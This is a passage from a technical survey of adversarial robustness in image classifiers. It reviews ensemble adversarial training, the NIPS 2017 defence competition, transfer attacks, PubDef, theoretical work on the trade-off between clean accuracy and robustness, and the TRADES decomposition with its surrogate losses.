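The maximum is taken over all pairs of models that the chosen network design can represent. Suppose there is one fixed attacker, and two such models agree on 90% of its images but only 60% of the future attacker's. The discrepancy is then at least 0.3. If the loss is the error rate, the theorem's upper bound on the future error is at least 30 percentage points above the training error.

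The theorem allows the future attacker to exceed the ℓ∞ budget, but its bound is useful only if the discrepancy is small, and nobody can check this for an attack that doesn't exist yet. Large networks can fit almost any labelling of their inputs, so if two attackers' images are distinguishable, there are probably two models with the same architecture that agree on one set and disagree on the other. The discrepancy would then be close to 1 and the bound would guarantee nothing. Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge that strong guarantees seem out of reach on ImageNet and rely on experiments instead.

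### Results on ImageNet

They tested the trained networks with 20 transfer attacks, made by applying each of five attack methods to four sources: three ordinary networks that had played no part in training, and an ensemble of all three. The table gives error rates at a budget of 16/256, with the highest error over all 20 attacks in the last column.

| Network | Training | Clean | White-box, one step | Worst transfer attack |
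|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3 | One-step | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3 | Ensemble, two fixed sources | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3 | Ensemble, three fixed sources | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | One-step | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Ensemble, two fixed sources | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

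For Inception ResNet v2, the ensemble method reduced the worst transfer error by 7.5 points compared with one-step training and added only 0.4 points to the clean error. For Inception v3, the third fixed source lowered the worst transfer error by only 0.6 points. It also raised the white-box error by 13.3 points, because the network saw fewer examples computed with its own gradients. Tramèr and colleagues infer that the method works mainly by separating the attack from the network during training, and that variety among the sources matters less.

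The gradients also became more informative. The one-step attack reached 13% and 18% of the best loss found on the two ensemble-trained Inception v3 networks, up from 7% after one-step training. Two gradient steps again did more damage than a random step followed by one gradient step. The networks were still not robust to an attacker who knows their weights. Under white-box multi-step attacks, their error rates were similar to those of the one-step-trained Inception v3, whose accuracy had fallen to 1.5% under such an attack.

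The MNIST results were less uniform. For one convolutional design, the worst transfer error fell from 29.3% with one-step training to 17.2% with one fixed source model and 14.5% with three. For a fully connected design, the error rose from 32.5% to 38.6% with one fixed source model and fell only to 29.8% with three.

### The NIPS 2017 competition

An outside test soon followed at NIPS 2017, a leading machine-learning conference, where Google Brain organised a contest that ran teams' attacks and defences against each other. Attackers could not query the defences, and the perturbation budget varied between 4/255 and 16/255 (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*). A defence's score was its average accuracy over all the attacks.

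The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 won the first development round with a score of 95.3%, while the runner-up scored 89.9%. The images were chosen to be easy, and the network classified 97.9% of the clean versions correctly. Tramèr's group then released the network's weights, and most of the final submissions built on that network. The final round tested 107 defences against 156 attacks on 5,000 secret images.

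| Defence in the final round | Rank | Average accuracy | Accuracy under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to remove perturbations | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| Random resizing and padding, then the ensemble-trained network | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| Random perturbation, then the ensemble-trained network | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| Ensemble-trained network alone | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The averages make every defence look stronger than it was, because 65 of the submitted attacks aimed at a particular wrong class, and such attacks were much weaker. The worst cases are more informative, and Tramèr and colleagues point out that defences built on their network did better than the winner on this measure. However, the network alone did worse than any of those defences, so much of their advantage must come from the random changes. Its 1.9% is also not a fair measure of robustness to transfer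 attacks, because attackers had its weights by then. The strongest attack on average, from a team at Tsinghua University, computed its examples on eight networks, including three ensemble-trained ones that Tramèr's group had released.

### Stronger transfer attacks

The robustness seen in the first round did not last long, even against attackers without access to the weights. In notes added to their paper in 2020, Tramèr and colleagues report that transfer attacks by Wu and colleagues caused at least 78% error on every network in the paper's ImageNet comparison. These attacks reduced the accuracy of the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 to 22%, compared with 73% under the strongest of the original 20 attacks. Ensemble training still did somewhat better than the other training methods, but it gave little protection. In the theorem's terms, the new attackers were too different from those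 used in training.

Researchers now use these networks mainly as targets. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025), for example, tests a new transfer attack on a set of defended models that includes three ensemble-trained Inception networks. Outside image classification, Zhang, Liu and Dong (2024), in *CARE*, tested ensemble defences on detectors of malware, network intrusions and spam. They concluded that existing ensemble adversarial training does not guarantee robustness against attackers who adapt to the defence. Their broad definition of the term covers training on several attack methods as well as on several source models.

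Transfer attacks have become more dangerous partly because of better algorithms, but the choice of source model also matters. Most earlier tests used undefended sources. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, ran nine attacks on 181 models. On CIFAR-10, the most effective attack from undefended sources raised the average error of defended models by 4.61 percentage points. The most effective attack from a defended source raised it by 17.19 points, and this effect depended little on how robust the defended source was.

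*Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) reports a larger gap on ImageNet at a budget of 16/255. Adversarially trained networks averaged 48.09% accuracy on examples computed on ordinary networks, and 13.16% on examples computed on other adversarially trained networks. The budget is four times the usual one for ImageNet, so these figures are weak evidence about robustness under standard conditions. The comparison between sources is still informative, because both sets of examples had the same budget.

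The two studies disagree about undefended targets. Awad and colleagues found that adversarially trained sources were also better at attacking these, reducing accuracy to 26.58%, compared with 32.88% for ordinary sources. Fenaux and colleagues found the opposite. On CIFAR-10, undefended sources caused an average error of 77.41% on undefended targets, and defended sources at most 28.21%. The studies used different attacks, budgets and models, any of which could explain the disagreement. They agree that an attacker facing a defended model should start from another defended model. Tramèr's 20 attacks all came from ordinary networks, so they probably understated the risk. His group tested transfer between only one pair of ensemble-trained networks and found no vulnerability.

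To choose the right kind of source model, an attacker must know or guess whether the target is defended. Fenaux and colleagues estimated the value of this knowledge by modelling the choice as a game. Revealing whether the target was defended helped the attacker in 11 of 18 combinations of attack and dataset, but never by more than 1.04 percentage points, so keeping this secret is a weak defence by itself.

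### PubDef

*PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023), the most direct successor to ensemble adversarial training, keeps that method's main limitation by design. It assumes that the defender can keep the weights secret and block attackers who send many queries. It also assumes that the attacker can't train a network and so has to compute adversarial examples on publicly available models. Under this threat model, the defender can take all the adversarial examples for training from public models and doesn't need any computed on the network being trained.

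The defender first sorts public models into four groups by how they were trained: ordinary, robust to ℓ∞ changes, robust to ℓ2 changes, and robust to common image corruptions such as blur. The defender then takes one source model from each group, computes PGD examples on it, and trains the new network on clean images and examples from a randomly chosen source. For CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the defender uses only three source models because public ℓ2-robust models are scarce.

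A small experiment on CIFAR-10 supports training one network on adversarial examples from several sources. Sitawarin and colleagues first trained four networks, each on examples from a different source. If the defender chooses among the four networks and the attacker chooses a source, both optimally, the expected accuracy is 73.0%. A single network trained on all four sources was between 90.4% and 96.3% accurate, depending on the source the attacker used.

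The main test combined 24 public models with 11 attack methods, for a total of 264 transfer attacks. Half of the public models were robust, so the test avoids the bias that Fenaux's group later described. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under the most damaging attack. The adversarially trained models are the most robust on RobustBench with the same network design.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
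|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.3% / 0.0% | 81.5% / 0.0% | 80.4% / 0.0% |
| Adversarial, for white-box attacks | 85.3% / 68.8% | 68.8% / 32.8% | 63.0% / 36.2% |
| PubDef | 96.1% / 88.6% | 76.2% / 50.8% | 78.6% / 63.0% |

PubDef did better on both measures for all three datasets. Almost all of the 264 attacks were new to the network, yet its accuracy under the worst of them was only 1.7 points lower on CIFAR-10, and 7.6 points lower on ImageNet, than under the attacks used in training. Sitawarin's team suspects that transferred examples vary in fewer ways than researchers had assumed. The choice of source models mattered more than it had in Tramèr's experiments. Leaving out the ℓ2-robust or the corruption-robust source lowered accuracy under attack by about 30%. Using all 24 public models instead of four raised it by only about one point and lowered clean accuracy by about the same amount.

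Fixed sources also save time, as they could have for Tramèr's group, because the defender has to generate the examples only once. Generating them takes as long as 16 passes of ordinary adversarial training. Each training pass then takes about a fifth as long as a pass of adversarial training, so a run of 50 takes about as long as 26 passes of adversarial training.

PubDef has such high clean accuracy because it protects against a much weaker attacker. White-box PGD with enough steps reduces its accuracy to 0%. On CIFAR-10, Square Attack with 1,000 queries reduces it to 8.8%, compared with 67.3% for the adversarially trained model. Adding random noise to the inputs, an existing defence against query attacks, raises these figures to 79.8% for PubDef and 78.9% for the adversarially trained model, but lowers PubDef's clean accuracy to 88.9%. An attacker with enough money could also collect data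 and train a private source model, and Sitawarin and colleagues warn that examples computed on it might get past the defence.

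## Whether accuracy and robustness must conflict

Adversarial training against white-box attacks usually lowers clean accuracy. Mądry's wide CIFAR-10 network, for example, lost 7.9 percentage points. The training method could be at fault, or the loss could be unavoidable for any robust classifier. Two research groups supported the second view by constructing data on which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Their proofs are correct, so the dispute is mostly about whether photographs resemble the constructed data.

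### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, define a task with two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input has d + 1 features:

- The reliable feature x₁ equals y with probability p, and −y otherwise.
- Each of the d weak features equals ηy plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, where η is a small number.

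With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a classifier that uses only x₁ is right 95% of the time. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak features has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01. Its sign is wrong only if the noise exceeds three standard deviations in the wrong direction, so a classifier that averages the weak features is right 99.87% of the time.

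Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to ε = 2η = 0.06. Subtracting 0.06y from each weak feature moves its mean from 0.03y to −0.03y, where it would be if the label were reversed, and the averaging classifier's accuracy falls to 0.13%. The reliable feature x₁ is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't flip its sign, and the classifier that uses only x₁ keeps its 95% accuracy.

A cleverer classifier might seem able to combine both kinds of feature and avoid the problem. Tsipras and colleagues prove that none can, whether linear or not. Let a be the classifier's error rate on clean inputs where x₁ matches the label, and b its error rate on clean inputs where x₁ is misleading. Then

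clean error = p·a + (1 − p)·b

Consider an input with label +1 and x₁ = +1. The attack gives it weak features typical of label −1 and leaves x₁ alone. It now looks exactly like a clean input with label −1 and a misleading x₁. The classifier answers +1 on a share b of such inputs. That answer is wrong for the clean inputs but right for the attacked ones. By the same reasoning, an attacked input with a misleading x₁ looks like a clean input of the other class with a correct x₁, and the classifier gets a share a of these right. Averaged over both labels,

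accuracy under attack = p·b + (1 − p)·a

Multiplying the clean error by p/(1 − p) gives p·b + a·p²/(1 − p). This is at least as large as the accuracy under attack, because p is at least one half. So if the clean error is at most δ (here an error rate, not a perturbation),

robust accuracy ≤ δ·p/(1 − p)

With p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. The reliable feature is wrong on 5% of clean inputs, so a classifier with 1% total error can misclassify at most a fifth of those. Under attack, 95% of inputs look like the clean ones where that feature is wrong, and the classifier gets at most a fifth of that 95% right, or 19% of all inputs.

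The cap on robust accuracy rises quickly as clean accuracy falls. It is 76% at a clean accuracy of 96%, and 95% at a clean accuracy of 95%, which the classifier that uses only x₁ achieves. In this example, giving up less than five points of clean accuracy can therefore add about 95 points of robust accuracy, but ordinary training optimizes only clean accuracy. For a standard linear classifier with η of at least 4/√d and p of at most 0.975, Tsipras and colleagues prove that ordinary training gives over 99% clean and under 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training gives a clean and robust accuracy of p.

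More data would not remove the conflict, because the bound holds for every classifier, however it was trained. The bound does require an attacker strong enough to reverse the weak features. Someone who knew the original distribution and saw the altered input would guess the opposite label, because the weak features together outweigh x₁, but the original label still counts as correct in the theorem.

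Features of this kind seem to exist in at least one real dataset. In a linear classifier, a feature raises the average margin in proportion to its correlation with the label, while the attacker can use it to lower the margin in proportion to ε. The feature therefore helps robustness only if its correlation exceeds roughly ε. Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to very weakly correlated pixels, while the adversarially trained one ignored pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold. They then used ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels. Beyond a certain point, adding weaker pixels raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness.

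People recognise pictures accurately even after small changes, which suggests that accuracy and robustness need not conflict. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than the best models on some benchmarks, perhaps because people ignore fragile features that the models use. Even if an accurate and robust classifier exists, a network may rely on such features and lose some accuracy when adversarial training stops it from using them.

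Later theoretical work makes the same limited claim. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that "there are distributions where" robust classifiers must have lower clean accuracy, which leaves open whether this is true of photographs. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves a similar result for simplified transformers that classify a new input from labelled examples supplied with it. Even with unlimited data, adversarial training lowers their clean accuracy by a fixed amount in all but one special case. The data again come from overlapping normal distributions.

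### Stripes with alternating labels

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) give a simpler example in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, the paper that introduces their training method TRADES. The input is a single number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They divide this interval into stripes of width ε and label them alternately negative and positive. With ε = 0.1, numbers from 0 to 0.1 are negative, numbers from 0.1 to 0.2 are positive, and so on.

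| Classifier | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the stripes exactly | 0 | 1 |
| Always answers "positive" | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The classifier that labels every stripe correctly makes no mistakes on clean inputs, but an attacker can always push an input into a neighbouring stripe. The constant classifier is wrong on half the inputs, with or without an attack.

In this example, no classifier can have a robust error below one half. Each number in a negative stripe can be paired with the number that is larger by ε, which has the opposite label, such as 0.04 with 0.14. An attacker can move either number to 0.09, where the classifier must give a single answer. That answer is wrong for one of the two, so at most half of all inputs can be classified correctly under attack.

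The example works because every input lies within ε of inputs with the opposite label. If the stripes were ten times as wide, the attacker could push only about 20% of the inputs across an edge, and that would be the exact classifier's robust error. If empty gaps of more than 2ε separated the stripes, a classifier that switched its answer in the middle of each gap would make no errors on clean or attacked inputs.

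When two inputs with opposite labels are between ε and 2ε apart, no classifier can be robust on both, because an attacker can move each of them to the point halfway between. But a classifier can still be right on both clean inputs and robust on one, and getting a clean input wrong would not make it more robust. Clean and robust accuracy conflict directly only when inputs with opposite labels are within ε of each other.

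The distribution used by Tsipras and colleagues also meets this condition, though less obviously. Normally distributed noise is unbounded, so any combination of weak features can occur with either label. Shifting every weak feature by 2η turns an input into a plausible member of the other class.

### How far apart real classes are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether real images come this close. For each image, they found the nearest image of a different class. They measured distance as the largest difference in any one pixel value, the same measure used for the ℓ∞ budget. The table gives the smallest distances, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as "dog" and "bird".

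| Dataset | Budget ε | 2ε | Closest training pair | Closest test and training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

All the distances exceed 2ε. The closest CIFAR-10 training images from different classes differ by about 54 colour levels in at least one value, while 2ε is about 16. The MNIST distances would exceed 2ε even with Mądry's larger budget of 0.3. To get these figures, Yang and colleagues had to exclude three bad images from SVHN, and three duplicate pairs and two noisy images from Restricted ImageNet. The duplicates included the same photograph labelled once as a cat and once as a dog, so no classifier can get both copies right.

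They then prove that separation is enough for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. Suppose that any two possible inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. For each class i, let Dᵢ(x) be the distance from x to the nearest possible member of that class, and let the classifier choose the class with the smallest distance. For a clean input of class y,

D_y(x) = 0, and Dᵢ(x) ≥ 2r for every other class i

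Moving the input by some amount changes each distance by at most that amount. After an attack of size r,

D_y(x′) ≤ r, and Dᵢ(x′) ≥ r

The correct class is still at least as close as any other, and closer if the attack is smaller than r. The classifier therefore has perfect clean and robust accuracy. Its scores also change gradually around the data, so Yang and colleagues suggest that training should aim for this smoothness.

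Yang and colleagues conclude that the conflict is not intrinsic to image classification. They point out that the classes in Tsipras and colleagues' example overlap and that the bound applies only when ε is at least 2η. Their conclusion is persuasive for the benchmark images themselves. They cite two studies that used optimal transport, a way of matching the members of one class with those of another, to calculate the lowest robust error any classifier could have on standard datasets, which was zero at the usual perturbation budgets.

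The evidence is less direct for images outside the datasets, because the theorem is about every image that could occur but the measurements cover only images that someone collected. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this gap and argue that if very similar images from different classes exist, they must be too rare to show up in the test sets.

Another of their measurements suggests that separation alone is weak evidence that a classifier can be learned. When they repeated the calculation on CIFAR-10 with randomly assigned labels, the smallest distances fell to 0.125 between training images and 0.098 between test and training images, both still above 2ε. A perfectly accurate and robust classifier would therefore exist for the randomly labelled images too, although nobody could learn to predict those labels for new images. Yang and colleagues take the lower minimum as evidence that real classes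 are better separated than random ones. But the average distance from a training image to the nearest one with a different label hardly changed, from 0.479 with the real labels to 0.476 with random ones.

### Why training may not find the robust classifier

The classifier in the proof requires every possible member of each class. A training algorithm has only a sample, so it must infer how to label the points between the training images. If the training images are used in place of the full classes, the result is the nearest-neighbour classifier, which assigns a new image to the class of the most similar training image. The random-label result suggests that this would work poorly on CIFAR-10, because images of the same class are not much closer to one another than to other images.

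To show that neural networks can at least represent a classifier that is both accurate and robust, Yang and colleagues trained standard networks with access to the test images. On CIFAR-10, one network reached 100.00% clean accuracy and 99.99% accuracy under attack. The corresponding figures were 99.99% and 99.98% on MNIST, and 100.00% and 99.90% on SVHN. Because the networks were trained on the test images, these results do not measure performance on new images, but they show that the networks can fit these particular images robustly.

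The results were much worse when the networks trained only on the training images. After PGD adversarial training on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 99.84% on the training images to 83.51% on the test images, and accuracy under PGD-10 fell from about 93.5% to 43.51%. An ordinarily trained network lost only 6.19 points of clean accuracy. The robust network was far smoother, and the steepest change in its scores within the budget averaged about a sixteenth of the ordinary network's. However, smoothness around the training images did not ensure correct answers around the test images.

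If overfitting causes some of the loss, methods that reduce overfitting should recover part of it. Yang and colleagues tried dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. On SVHN, dropout raised the clean accuracy of a TRADES network from 91.85% to 94.10% and its accuracy under PGD-10 from 54.37% to 62.41%. Since both improved, the earlier network was not at an unavoidable limit. With PGD adversarial training on CIFAR-10, dropout raised clean accuracy from 83.51% to 85.20% but lowered accuracy under PGD-10 from 43.51% to 43.07%. Yang and colleagues trained all the networks without weight decay, a common safeguard that keeps weights small, so the gaps may be larger than with a typical training setup.

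### Too few examples

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows why adding altered examples with correct labels to the training data can make a model less accurate, even when a model that is both accurate and robust exists.

Their illustration is a curve-fitting problem in which the true function is a staircase. Given a few points on the steps, a method that favors smooth curves fits a nearly straight line, which stays close to the whole staircase. Suppose the training set also includes slightly shifted copies of each point, at the same height. The copies are correct because each step is flat. The curve now has to be flat around each training point and climb in between. The smoothest such curve strays far from the staircase where training points are scarce. With enough points on every step, the problem would disappear.

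The same thing happens in a linear model small enough to work out by hand. Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 1) and the only training input is (0, 0, 1), whose correct output is 1. Many weight vectors fit this example. A method that chooses the smallest one gets (0, 0, 1), which is wrong only in the first weight. If we add the input (1, 1, 0), whose correct output is also 1, the smallest weights that fit both examples are (½, ½, 1). The error in the first weight has halved, but the second weight, which was correct, is now off by ½.

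Whether this helps depends on which features vary most in the test data. Write λ₁ and λ₂ for the average squared values of the first two features, and suppose that the features are uncorrelated. The average squared error is

before: λ₁
after: λ₁/4 + λ₂/4

The extra example raises the test error whenever λ₂ is more than three times λ₁. With λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 10, the error rises from 1 to 2.75. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that this can't happen once the training examples cover every direction in the input space, or if all directions matter equally for the test error.

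If a shortage of data causes the loss of clean accuracy, the loss should shrink as the training set grows. Raghunathan and colleagues found that it did on CIFAR-10. Tsipras and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. In their experiments, adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, and reduced it when there were more. Concurrent theoretical work by Min and others, which Raghunathan and colleagues discuss, may reconcile the two results. In that analysis, the loss caused by a weak attacker first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks to nothing, while the loss caused by a strong attacker is permanent. The two sets of experiments could be showing different parts of such a curve, but neither establishes what would happen with unlimited data.

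The explanation suggests a remedy, robust self-training, which other researchers had proposed to improve robustness. An ordinary model first labels many unlabelled images, and a second model then trains adversarially on these and the original images. The second model learns to resist small changes to its inputs while staying close to the ordinary model's predictions across a much wider range of inputs. For noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the final model's clean error is no higher than the ordinary model's, and that its robust error equals its clean error.

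They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images and a budget of 8/255.

| Training | Unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| PGD adversarial training | No | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary self-training | Yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training with PGD | Yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |

The extra unlabelled images raised the adversarially trained network's clean accuracy by 4.5 points and its accuracy under attack by 12.7 points. This is strong evidence that much of the usual loss is avoidable. Some loss remained because ordinary training can use the unlabelled images too. With them, the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training fell from 7.9 points to 4.6. For smaller budgets, robust self-training had a lower clean error than ordinary training on the labelled images alone, at every size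 of labelled training set that Raghunathan and colleagues tried.

The trade-off also depends on how the images are changed. When images were rotated by up to 30 degrees and shifted slightly, training on the worst of ten random changes to each image raised clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%, and robust self-training raised it to 95.8%. Ordinary photographs are often rotated or shifted, which may be why training on such images also improves accuracy on unaltered ones.

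### Too simple a class of models

Unlimited data would not help if the chosen kind of model couldn't express a robust classifier. In *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, Nakkiran (2019) constructs tasks where a simple model can be accurate, but only a more complex one can also be robust.

In one example, each of n features equals the label, +1 or −1, with probability 0.51 and the opposite value with probability 0.49. Adding up the features gives a very accurate linear classifier. With n = 40,000, the sum averages 800 in the direction of the correct label, with a standard deviation of about 200. But an attacker who can change each feature by 0.5 can shift the sum by 20,000. Random noise within the same limits does almost no harm.

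A slightly more complex classifier defeats the attack by rounding each feature to the nearer of +1 and −1 before adding. This restores the original values exactly. Linear classifiers can't round, so they face a real trade-off. Using fewer features leaves the attacker less to work with but makes the classifier less accurate. For classifiers that add up some subset of the features, Nakkiran proves that

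robust error + (clean error)^γ ≥ 1

where γ is a positive constant that doesn't depend on n. As the clean error approaches zero, the robust error must approach one. The trade-off is as severe as the one that Tsipras and colleagues describe, but here the restriction to linear classifiers causes it.

Rounding takes little computation, but Nakkiran gives another example where robust classification takes a great deal. The input contains a string of bits z and one extra number equal to ε·g(z), where g(z) is the label and the function g is extremely hard to compute. An ordinary classifier can read the label from the extra number. An attacker who can change each input value by up to ε can erase that number, so a robust classifier has to compute g from the bits, which takes time exponential in the length of z.

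Mądry's experiments with network size give this explanation some support, since small networks that learned the digits under ordinary training failed under PGD training. The evidence is weaker for large networks. Raghunathan and colleagues object that deep networks are flexible enough to fit even random labels, and Yang and colleagues showed, by training on the test images, that standard designs can be robust on almost all of the images in MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. But the robust rule could still be too complex for current networks, because fitting a fixed set of images is easier than expressing a rule that works on all images.

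Nakkiran also lists computational difficulty as a possibility. A robust classifier might exist, and the data might be enough to identify it, but no efficient algorithm could find it. Bubeck and others have constructed a task for which this is true under standard cryptographic assumptions.

### How far adversarial training moves the boundary

If the class of models is completely flexible, adversarial training may still choose a different classifier from ordinary training. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, measure the difference as a distance between decision boundaries. They compare the most accurate possible classifier for two classes with one that minimizes the robust error exactly, allowing any classifier at all. Within any bounded region, the distance between the two is at most

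C·√ε if the most accurate boundary may have corners
C·ε if it is smooth

where C depends on the data but not on ε. The result holds for ℓ∞ and for every other norm, with a suitable definition of "smooth" for each.

A corner shows where the square root comes from. Under attack, inputs within about ε of the boundary are at risk, so a longer boundary means more robust error. Rounding off a corner at a distance r from its tip shortens the boundary by an amount proportional to r, which saves about ε·r. It also puts an area proportional to r² on the wrong side. Close to the boundary the two classes are almost equally likely, and the difference grows in proportion to the distance, so the cost of these errors is proportional to r³. Leaving out constant factors, the net change in robust error is

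r³ − ε·r

which is lowest at r = √(ε/3). Reducing the budget to a quarter therefore halves the distance by which adversarial training cuts the corner. A smooth boundary has no such tip to remove and moves only in proportion to ε.

The loss of clean accuracy is smaller than these distances may suggest, because the boundary moves through a region where both classes are almost equally likely. If the boundary moves by a distance D, the extra clean error is at most proportional to D². For a smooth boundary, this limit is proportional to ε², so halving a small budget ε would cut it by three quarters.

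Morris and colleagues assume that inputs can occur everywhere and that the likelihoods of the two classes cross at the boundary. Under these assumptions, accuracy and robustness can conflict, but the theorem limits how much. Yang and colleagues instead assume an empty gap between the classes, in which case accuracy and robustness need not conflict if ε is small enough.

The result is consistent with the bound that Tsipras and colleagues proved. The new estimate describes how the boundary moves as ε shrinks for fixed data, whereas the earlier bound applies only when ε is at least 2η, the distance between the class averages in each weak feature. Morris and colleagues wrongly describe that earlier bound as covering only linear classifiers.

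Morris and Murray had earlier estimated that the distance shrinks like ε^(1/(d+2)), where d is the number of input dimensions. For a CIFAR image, d is 3,072, so their estimate hardly changes when ε becomes a thousand times smaller. The new rates do not depend on d, but the constant C does, and in the smooth case it grows in proportion to d. At ε = 8/255, d·ε is about 96, while pixel values only run from 0 to 1. Unless the rest of C is very small, the theorem puts no useful limit on how far the boundary moves for CIFAR-10.

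Morris and colleagues also prove a version for finite training sets, which requires a number of examples that grows like ε^(−Cd), where C here is between 1.5 and 3. Even with C = 1.5, a budget of ε = 8/255 and d = 3,072 dimensions, that number has more than 6,900 digits. The number needed in practice may be far smaller, because photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values and the theorem does not use that structure.

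## TRADES and the division of robust error into two parts

PGD adversarial training offers no direct way to choose how much clean accuracy to give up for robustness. To provide one, Zhang and colleagues split robust error into two parts, found a training loss for each, and gave the second loss an adjustable weight. They called the method TRADES, for "TRadeoff-inspired Adversarial DEfense via Surrogate-loss minimization".

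### Clean error plus boundary error

The theory covers two classes, labelled +1 and −1. A classifier gives each input x a score f(x), and the sign of the score is its answer. The answer is right if the score has the same sign as the label y, which means that y·f(x) > 0. Zhang and colleagues define three error rates, where x′ stands for any input within the budget ε of x:

- The clean error R_clean is the share of inputs with y·f(x) ≤ 0.
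- The robust error R_rob is the share of inputs for which some x′ has y·f(x′) ≤ 0.
- The boundary error R_bdy is the share of inputs with y·f(x) > 0 for which some x′ has f(x)·f(x′) ≤ 0. The classifier gets these inputs right, but they lie within ε of its decision boundary.

The first and third add up to the second:

R_rob = R_clean + R_bdy

To prove this, take any input that counts towards the robust error. If the classifier gets it wrong even without an attack, it belongs to the clean error. Otherwise y·f(x) is positive, and y·f(x′) is zero or negative for some x′. Multiplying the two gives f(x)·f(x′) ≤ 0, because y² = 1, so the input belongs to the boundary error.

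Conversely, every clean error is a robust error, because the attacker may leave the input unchanged. So is every boundary error, because f(x) has the correct sign and f(x′) does not. No input can belong to both parts, so their shares add up to the robust error.

The two parts of robust error can move in opposite directions. With ordinary training, Mądry's wide CIFAR-10 network had a clean error of 4.8% and a boundary error of 91.7% under PGD-20. With PGD training, the clean error rose to 12.7% and the boundary error fell to 41.5%.

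### Losses that stand in for errors

Gradient descent can't minimize these error rates directly. An input counts as either 0 or 1, so a small change to the weights usually changes nothing and the gradient is zero. Training therefore minimizes a surrogate loss φ(y·f(x)), which changes smoothly, or nearly so, with the score. Zhang and colleagues list four examples:

| Loss | φ(α) | ψ(θ) |
|---|---|---|
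| Hinge | max(1 − α, 0) | θ |
| Sigmoid | 1 − tanh(α) | θ |
| Exponential | e^(−α) | 1 − √(1 − θ²) |
| Logistic | log₂(1 + e^(−α)) | ½(1 − θ)·log₂(1 − θ) + ½(1 + θ)·log₂(1 + θ) |

The function ψ converts between error and loss. It comes from *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, where Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) studied when minimizing a surrogate loss also minimizes the clean error.

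Consider a single input whose label is +1 with probability η. A score of α has an expected loss of

η·φ(α) + (1 − η)·φ(−α)

Let H(η) be the lowest expected loss any score can achieve, and H⁻(η) the lowest for a score that is zero or has the sign of the less likely label. A loss is classification-calibrated if H⁻(η) > H(η) whenever η is not exactly one half. In other words, a score that favours the less likely label always has a higher expected loss than the lowest achievable.

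With the hinge loss and η = 0.7, the best score is 1, which has an expected loss of 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. Among scores that aren't positive, the best is 0, with an expected loss of 1. The difference is 0.4, so the hinge loss passes the test at this value of η.

A loss can be convex and always fall as the score improves, yet still not be calibrated. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of a loss equal to e^(−2α) for α ≤ 0 and e^(−α) for α > 0. If the label is −1 with probability 0.6, the score with the lowest expected loss is exactly 0, which favours neither label. The kink at zero causes this failure. They prove that a convex loss is calibrated exactly when its slope at zero is well defined and negative.

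For an input with η = 0.7, a classifier that chooses the less likely label is wrong 70% of the time instead of 30%. The extra error is 0.4, or |2η − 1| in general. When the extra error is θ, the extra loss is at least H⁻((1 + θ)/2) − H((1 + θ)/2). The function ψ(θ) is the largest convex function that never exceeds this difference.

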